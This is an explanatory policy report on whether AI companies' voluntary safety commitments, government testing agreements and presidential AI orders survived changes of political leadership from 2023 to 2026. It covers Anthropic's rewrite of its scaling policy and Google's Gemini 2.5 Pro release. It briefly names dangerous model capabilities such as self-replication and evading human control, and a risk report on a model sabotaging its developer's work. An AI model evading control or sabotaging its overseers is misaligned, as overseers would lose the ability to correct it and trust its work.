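# Whether AI companies' voluntary safety commitments and government testing agreements survive changes in political leadership

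## The promises, the agreements and the changes of government

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make to governments about how they will test, protect and report on their most capable models. Government testing agreements go further. They are signed documents that let government scientists examine a company's model, often before its public release. The first of these arrangements were made in 2023 and 2024, and most are not based on a statute. Joe Biden in the United States, Rishi Sunak in Britain, Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea and Justin Trudeau in Canada led the governments that obtained them, and all four have since left office.

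Their successors inherited a mix of arrangements. A company could drop some of them without telling anyone, and a president could cancel some with a signature. Whether each one has lasted depends on who had the power to end it and whether they wanted to.

### What governments want to test, and when

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but companies' commitments have defined the term differently. When seven companies made promises to the White House in July 2023, they limited several of them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The version in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. For a second group of companies that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared new models with each company's own best existing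 model. If a company trailing the industry released its strongest model yet, the September wording could therefore cover that model even though the July wording did not. Sixteen companies adopted a third definition at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

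The worry behind all three is that such a model may have dangerous abilities its makers did not plan. The White House list includes helping someone acquire biological, chemical or radiological weapons, finding and exploiting flaws in software, controlling physical systems, and self-replication. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's design whether it has these abilities, so testers have to probe for them, partly through red-teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully.

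Timing matters because a developer has fewer options once it releases a model. Before then, it can add safeguards, delay the release or decide not to release the model at all. Once the model is out, anyone with an account can try to misuse it, and if the company has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

Companies run such tests themselves, but they also profit from releasing the model, and they lack the classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that governments hold. In the United States, a small body in the Commerce Department does the testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had become CAISSI by October 2026; this report calls it "the US testing center" throughout. In May 2026 the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards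 and Technology (NIST), wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which was also called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

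### Why the promises came before the laws

In July 2023, with no law ready from Congress, the Biden administration turned to voluntary pledges from AI companies. Officials meant the pledges as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for legislation, according to O'Brien and Miller's Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The administration's fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), promised an executive order and a bipartisan bill.

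The pledges were written as a stopgap. The companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. It is hard to hold a company to an intention, and the drafters made no provision for what happens if the regulations never come.

O'Brien and Miller pointed out early on that the commitments called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. They quoted James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who said that many technology companies do not live up to voluntary pledges. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found it unclear how much force the promises would have without legislation. They also noted that the companies had promised to test but had not said how a bad result would affect the decision to release. The Seoul signatories partly filled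 this gap by promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. Even the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who supported the Seoul text, said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, in a statement printed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). By 2026 OpenAI, one of the first seven signatories, was asking Congress for mandatory national requirements, arguing that voluntary commitments were no longer enough.

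### Five instruments, from the weakest to the strongest

A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law or contract obliges the company to keep. The company can stop complying at any time without saying so. The Seoul signatories did undertake to explain publicly any changes to their approaches, but that undertaking is also voluntary. A government cannot cancel a company's pledge, though it can stop taking an interest in it. One indirect legal constraint in the United States is that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies whose public claims deceive consumers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted the commission's activity on AI at the time. However, the commission chooses its own cases and presidents appoint its members, so this constraint also depends on who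 is in power.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of what two parties intend to do. Unlike a pledge, it has a signatory on each side, so officials know whom to call and what they may ask for, but it is usually no more enforceable than a pledge. The Australian Government (2026) and Anthropic stated in their MOU that they did not intend it to have legal effect. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first American testing agreements, also MOUs, as non-binding.

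Either party to a voluntary memorandum can withdraw immediately. Some of these memoranda, such as the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), have no end date. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months, Google DeepMind promised Britain's AI Security Institute priority technical access to its frontier models. The parties declared that memorandum voluntary and not legally binding, so the 36-month term sets when it lapses but gives neither side a right to performance before then.

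An executive order is a US president's directive to federal agencies. The president who signed it, or any later one, can revoke it in a day. Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. An executive order is stronger than an MOU because officials must obey it while it is in force, but it may not change companies' legal obligations. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 sets up a system for developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stressed that the order encourages this access without requiring it, and expressly disclaims any licensing scheme.

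If one side breaks a contract, the other can take it to court, and a new government inherits its predecessor's contracts. Depending on its wording, a contract may end on a fixed date or after notice, which can be as short as a few weeks. US agencies commonly reserve the right to end a purchase for their own convenience. Federal laboratories also use a form of contract for joint research with companies, called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). A document titled "agreement" may be a binding contract or a memorandum that either side may ignore.

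A statute is the hardest to undo. Repealing a federal law takes a vote of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. This usually takes months and often years. A British or Canadian government with a solid majority can repeal a law faster. Even without repeal, courts can strike a law down, Congress can displace a state's law with a federal one (preemption), and an unsympathetic administration can leave a law on the books but underfund the office that enforces it.

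### Who governed then and who governs now

The table lists the main arrangements. Canada's entry is a voluntary code of conduct that Trudeau's government launched in September 2023 for advanced generative AI.

| Date | Arrangement | Form | In office then | In office now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | White House safety pledges | Pledge | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Donald Trump (Republican) |
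| September 2023 | Canadian code of conduct | Pledge | Justin Trudeau (Liberal) | Mark Carney (Liberal) |
| October 2023 | Biden's order on AI | Executive order | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Donald Trump (Republican) |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments: Britain | Pledge | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Andy Burnham (Labour) |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments: South Korea | Pledge | Yoon Suk Yeol (People Power Party) | Lee Jae Myung (Democratic Party) |
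| August 2024 | US testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | MOU | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Donald Trump (Republican) |
| February to December 2025 | British memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | MOU | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Andy Burnham (Labour) |
| May 2026 | US testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Signed agreement | Donald Trump (Republican) | Donald Trump (Republican) |
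| June 2026 | Trump's order on early access to models | Executive order | Donald Trump (Republican) | Donald Trump (Republican) |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six companies | Pledge | Donald Trump (Republican) | Donald Trump (Republican) |

The most visible kind of change is a new governing party. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, six weeks after the Seoul summit. Trump took over from Biden in January 2025, and Lee won the South Korean presidency that June, after the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon. A new party has no obligation to continue its predecessor's projects and may have campaigned against them. It may also have different priorities. In November 2026, for example, Lee pledged to mobilize all government resources to put South Korea at the front of the AI race, according to IANS's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead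 global AI race* (2026).

Sometimes a new leader takes over from the same party, as when Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025. In Britain, Starmer announced his resignation on June 22, 2026, and Burnham took office on July 20 without a general election, as ABC News' *Why Britain is getting a new prime minister without a general election* (2026) explained. These handovers are less disruptive than a change of party, but they can be frequent. Burnham is the seventh British prime minister in a decade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UK Will Have Its Seventh Prime Minister in a Decade* (2026), and the five who both took and left office between July 2016 and July 2026 lasted two years each on average. Google DeepMind's memorandum has a longer term, 36 months, and has already outlasted the prime minister in office when it began, who left seven months later.

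A government's emphasis can also change when the same party stays in power. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) promises new AI legislation over five years, but Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, found that the plan contained little on safety.

Policy can also reverse under one leader, without an election or resignation. Trump's administration spent 2025 loosening AI rules, then moved toward testing models before release in the spring of 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a "sharp change". The shift toward more government testing shows that a change of policy can strengthen an arrangement as well as weaken it.

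### Four tests of survival

People who say that a commitment has survived may mean quite different things, and it helps to ask four questions separately.

1. Does the text still stand, in the sense that nobody has withdrawn, revoked or replaced it and it has not expired?
2. Does the government now in office still ask for it?
3. Do the companies still do it?
4. Is its content the same?

Each question needs its own evidence. A document's still being online proves little about the first and nothing about the second. The September 2023 pledges, for example, are on an archived copy of Biden's White House website, kept as a historical record. An official act by the new government is stronger evidence. The page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added more signatories in February 2025, seven months after Labour came to power.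 The third question requires evidence of conduct, and the answer may be a fraction. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, and twelve companies had published the kind of safety policy that the signatories promised, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The first American testing agreements continued after the change of government, but in renegotiated form. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding giving the US testing center access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* tied the agreements to Biden's executive order and the White House pledges, and set out joint research on safety risks and how to reduce them. By May 2026 Trump's officials had renegotiated both,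 and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

The original text no longer stands, but the government still asks for access and has extended the request to three more companies. The companies appear to be complying, since the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, although NIST did not break the total down by developer. Testing before release continues, but NIST's 2024 announcement was mainly about safety research, while the 2026 announcement puts national security first and adds the aim of understanding where the United States stands in international AI competition.

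## The safety pledges of 2023 and 2024 and what became of them

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

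In the original text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company promised to:

1. have both its own staff and outsiders red-team every major new model, looking for help with weapons, hacking ability, self-replication and bias, among other things;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees;
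4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools that let people recognize AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on every significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the safety tests it went through;
7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

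The promises set no deadlines and call for no progress reports, but some are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, or whether it pays people who report flaws. Others require very little. A company need only "establish or join a forum" to meet much of the second promise, and the eighth describes work that an AI company would probably do anyway.

### What the companies could show for them

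The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from the outside. They used the original wording to split the eight promises into 30 smaller ones, then looked for evidence on each from all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The team ignored press reports, leaks and outside analyses. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

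The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13. The seven companies from the first round averaged 69 percent and the eight from the second round 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspected that the promises fitted the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories barely develop models of their own and have few model weights to protect.

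The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 percent, but the company scores they report work out at 17.) The companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and both earned it through a second, more specific document, the memorandum each had signed with the US testing center in August 2024. The highest average, 92 percent for watermarking, overstates compliance because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent.

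These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the sixth promise required them to publish anything. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it disclosed nothing, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they secure model weights. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues suggested that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months on what they had changed.

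The cutoff date fell three weeks before Trump took office, so the scores cover only how companies treated the pledges while the government that had obtained them was still in power.

### Whether anyone could enforce them

The only plausible legal way to enforce the pledges is for the Federal Trade Commission to bring a case over deceptive claims. The commission would have to show that a company made a statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affected their choices. The case would be fairly simple if a company announced that outsiders had tested its model when they had not.

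Most of the White House text would be much harder for the commission to use. The companies promised to "invest in" security, "work toward" sharing information and "prioritize" research, and almost any company can point to something it has done that fits those terms. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments, and the team named ambiguous wording as a core reason. A commission lawyer would face the same ambiguity in court. The companies also made these promises to a government, and few customers will have chosen a chatbot because of them. A company worried about the commission can reduce its exposure by no longer repeating the promise in public.

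### After the change of government in Washington

Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not undo the pledges, as Wang and colleagues noted, but his officials do not appear to have endorsed them. They renegotiated the two testing agreements that Biden's officials had linked to the pledges, and in September 2026 they obtained new promises from six companies in the White House accord. The 2023 pledges therefore pass the first of the four tests, because nobody has withdrawn them, but fail the second, because the current government does not ask for them.

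Even the first test is not entirely clear-cut, because the companies meant the promises to last only until regulations replaced them. Congress has passed no such regulations, but California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The drafters did not specify whose regulations would count. A company could argue that the new laws have already replaced part of its 2023 promise to report on safety, though it would struggle to argue the same about its promises on bug bounties or discrimination research.

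Anthropic is the only company known to have taken the text down. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the pledges had disappeared from Anthropic's website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honor its voluntary commitments. Anthropic appears to have given no notice of the change. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* noted that the company left up another set of Biden-era promises, on sexual images made with AI.

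Politics is an obvious explanation, because Anthropic deleted the text six weeks after the inauguration and it included a promise to research discrimination, a subject the new administration disliked. But a company trying to erase its links with Biden would presumably have removed both sets. Anthropic may have thought one subject more partisan than the other, or it may have been tidying its website. Clark's reply left the reason unclear.

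Whatever the motive, the practices seem to have outlasted the web page. In July 2026 Anthropic had a page about its voluntary commitments that described its red-teaming, bug bounties, controls on access to weights and model reports, and listed the pledges each of these serves. The company named codes and pledges from the G7, Seoul and New Delhi, and elsewhere on the page a Trump White House initiative on educating young people about AI, but none of these references is to the July 2023 promises. This is the company's own account, and nobody has repeated Wang and colleagues' exercise with later evidence on the third test, whether companies still do what they promised.

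### The Seoul commitments

The eight promises also appear in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024. In AGORA's copy, the signatories affirm a list of "current best practices" that matches the White House list item by item, often in the same words. Nine of the 16 White House signatories were among the first 16 companies to sign in Seoul: the original seven, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven Seoul signatories, including xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had made no promises to the White House.

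The new element was each company's promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe the safeguards that would keep its models below them. The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

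Several signatories missed the deadline. In March 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI among the signatories without a framework. All four were still on the list in December 2025, as was Inflection AI, one of the original seven White House signatories. IBM had summarized its existing practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

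American politics does not explain the gaps very well. Leaving IBM and Samsung aside, six of the 20 signatories had published nothing to fulfill the pledge by December 2025. Three are Chinese (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI), one is French, one belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, and only Inflection AI is American. Trump's election gave the five foreign ones no obvious reason to publish less. All six had signed a text that set no penalty for not publishing.

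The British government followed up after its change of leadership, at least by adding signatories in February 2025. It is unclear whether Lee's government in South Korea has asked anything of the signatories. Although the two governments hosted the summit where the commitments were made, neither had much of a claim on most of the companies. Under the text, a signatory shares information too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as its "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Of the first 16 signatories, two have their headquarters in South Korea, none in Britain and nine in the United States, where the administration has also changed since the summit.

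Later summits have also moved on to other subjects. On its page, Anthropic cites the Seoul commitments for its work on risk assessment and outside testing, and the New Delhi pledge for research on AI's economic effects and for making its models work in more languages.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025 a group of British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public for free on March 25 without publishing anything about safety tests. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, which also published the legislators' letter, describes what followed. In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". On April 16 Google published a model card, a short report on how it had built and tested the model, with no mention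 of outside testing. On April 28 it added a reference to outside testers, but neither the updated card nor Google's later technical reports named them.

Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, counted 60 signatures on the letter; PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) puts the number at 63, from more than ten parties. The legislators called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other outside testers of each model. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through checks by Britain's AI Security Institute. But it had confirmed to *Time* that the institute did not have access before the release.

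Whether Google broke its Seoul commitments depends on the promise. It had promised to assess risks before deployment, and it said it had tested the model internally before release, so PauseAI accused it only of violating the spirit of that promise. The case is stronger on the promise to explain how governments take part. When reporters asked in April whether the British institute had tested the model, Google did not answer. But the drafters in Seoul had set no deadline for this explanation and had not defined deployment, which left unclear whether releasing a model labelled "experimental" counted.

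The older White House text is stricter on this point, since the companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases" and made no exception for experimental ones. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023. By then a new administration was in office, and the complaint came from legislators in another country.

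Nolan reported that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That was a reasonable argument under the Seoul definition, because OpenAI's o3 model was more capable on many benchmarks. In July 2023, however, the companies had promised reports on models more powerful than any "currently" released, and listed GPT-4 as an example of a released model. GPT-4.1 was very probably covered by that promise if "currently" means July 2023, but not if the bar rises with each new release.

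None of the three companies blamed politics. Google cited the stage its product had reached, and OpenAI cited its model's rank among its own products. Their critics worried more about competition. Lord Browne of Ladyton, who had signed the legislators' letter, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. The change of president may have reduced the consequences of publishing late, but Google's conduct looks like that of a company hurrying a strong model to market.

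### How Anthropic rewrote its framework

The Seoul signatories may change their approaches if they explain why. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, according to its own list of versions.

Under the original policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put in place a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

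Anthropic began to loosen these terms while Biden was still president. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, and it argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. In the same revision of its policy, it widened an exception to its promise to pause, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. At first Anthropic could relax its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

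In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard by excluding more kinds of disloyal insider from the threats it promised to defend against. It first put the standard's safeguards into effect that same month. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the timing suggests that it had found the original standard hard to meet.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026. The table draws mainly on Williams and Freund's comparison of the two versions.

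| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, with an exception if rivals did less | No such promise, though Anthropic remains free to pause |
| Protecting weights from foreign states | A standard for Anthropic itself at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
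| AI that automates AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks, once a model could replace a junior researcher | A higher threshold, at which Anthropic pursues safety goals that it sets and publishes itself |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | In force | In force |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

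Anthropic kept the Seoul commitments on its list of pledges after this revision, although it had dropped its promise to pause from the policy that was supposed to put them into practice. The Seoul text still commits the company to stop in the same situation. Anthropic followed the agreed procedure by announcing the change and publishing its reasons. On the fourth test, the wording of the Seoul text has not changed since 2024, but one of its leading signatories now promises less in the policy meant to carry it out.

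### Politics, competition and technical limits

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite, and they correspond fairly closely to the three explanations one would want to test.

The technical reason was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials end. Some of the safeguards might also be unachievable. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND described the highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible".

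The second reason was competition. The argument is that if Anthropic slowed down to build expensive safeguards and its rivals did not, it would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and leave less careful companies in the lead. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

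The third factor was politics. In 2023 Anthropic had expected that by the time its models became really dangerous, governments would see the danger and help impose safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, it wrote, policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth, in a climate it called "anti-regulatory".

This last explanation is somewhat doubtful if it means that Trump's election caused the change. Congress passed no law on frontier safety under Biden either, and Anthropic had already written its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, a month before the election. The laws in California, New York and Europe also show that politics was not all moving in one direction. The new administration made federal help less likely, and Anthropic had built its policy hoping for that help. But the company would have faced the same competitors and ambiguous test results under a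 Democratic president.

The state laws may even have preserved some of what the company dropped. Williams and Freund noted that the 2026 version of the policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. Anthropic covers all three in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document published in December 2025 to satisfy California's law and other legal requirements.

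A less flattering reason for the timing is that Anthropic was close to triggering its own rules. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The new version removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covered some of what the old rule would have required. According to Williams and Freund, the company itself argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring heavy burdens.

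Critics mostly worried about trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic's defenders could point to the exception, which had always made the promise to pause conditional. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the rewrite on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives everyone a reason to weaken their commitments further.

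Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favorable. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for a company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells. Their main reservations were that the company still largely assesses its own work, and that other companies might copy the retreat without the extra reporting. Anthropic later tightened the arrangement so that, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, could demand an outside review of the risk reports.

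In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the overall risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also stopped tracking the ability to persuade people as a risk, and left that to its rules on how people may use its products. The first change is, on its face, about competition. It came three months after Trump took office, but Anthropic had adopted a very similar exception under Biden, six months before OpenAI did, so the change of president is not needed to explain it.

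### A delay that no promise required

In a filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the remaining threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Under the version of the policy that Williams and Freund analyzed, meeting the threshold meant that the company should pursue its own published safety goals, but it did not have to stop anything.

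On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay anyway, but reports differed on what was delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delay in releasing models, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), gave the most specific account. It reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. A later start would normally mean a later release, so the accounts may not conflict.

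Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the release of its next model anyway. The policy text alone would not have led anyone to expect this, and readers of the old policy might have expected a pause that never came. Anthropic's motives are hard to separate. Amodei cited safety and security, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers who had once been its allies. Its shares rose on the news. There is no sign that the government asked for the delay.

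Amodei said he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described the company's voluntary measures as first steps toward the laws he wanted, which would bind every frontier developer and include limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

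## Presidential orders from 2023 to 2026

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, imposed one binding requirement on frontier developers without a new law. Trump ended that requirement less than 15 months later. In June 2026 he signed his own order on frontier models, but compliance is voluntary.

### Biden's reporting duty

An executive order binds only federal officials, so a president who wants to require something of private companies needs a statute that already lets officials demand it. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry for national defense and collect information about it. His order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop,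 "dual-use foundation models". The term meant large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

Each company had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
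- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done about them.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

In the July 2023 pledges, companies had only promised to work toward sharing information of this kind. The order required them to report it. However, the reporting provision did not require any particular test, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no results to hand over. The provision also gave officials no power to delay a release.

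Critics objected that Congress wrote the act for wartime supply problems, and that requiring routine reports on a commercial technology stretched it too far. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

### When a training run crosses the threshold

Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in for danger because officials cannot test a model before it exists. Until the Commerce Department defined a better measure, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations, such as a multiplication). The threshold was 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA.

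Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume these run at 40 percent of their top speed.

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The run would cross the threshold on its 145th day. The company would have had to report it sooner, because the duty also covered planned training. If the data were mainly biological, the same chips would cross the lower threshold in about three and a half hours.

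Clusters had a separate reporting threshold, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections. The 20,000 chips in the example have a fifth of that capacity, so the company would have to report its model but not its cluster. With 100,000 chips, it would have to report both, and the training run would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

At first, the threshold covered very few models. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, at about a fifth of the threshold, and developers only began to exceed it around the time Trump took office.

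The Commerce Department first asked companies for information directly. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule that would require developers to report every quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months. They would also have to answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau had not finished the rule by January 2025.

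### What the revocation ended

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda, which ended the order's instructions to officials. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so the secretary of commerce could still have used it to ask for reports, but was no longer instructed to do so.

The proposed rule never took effect because the bureau did not finalize it. If the bureau had done so in 2024, the revocation alone would probably not have removed the rule. The new administration would have had to withdraw it separately, normally after inviting public comment. That would have delayed the end of the duty by some months but would be unlikely to have prevented it.

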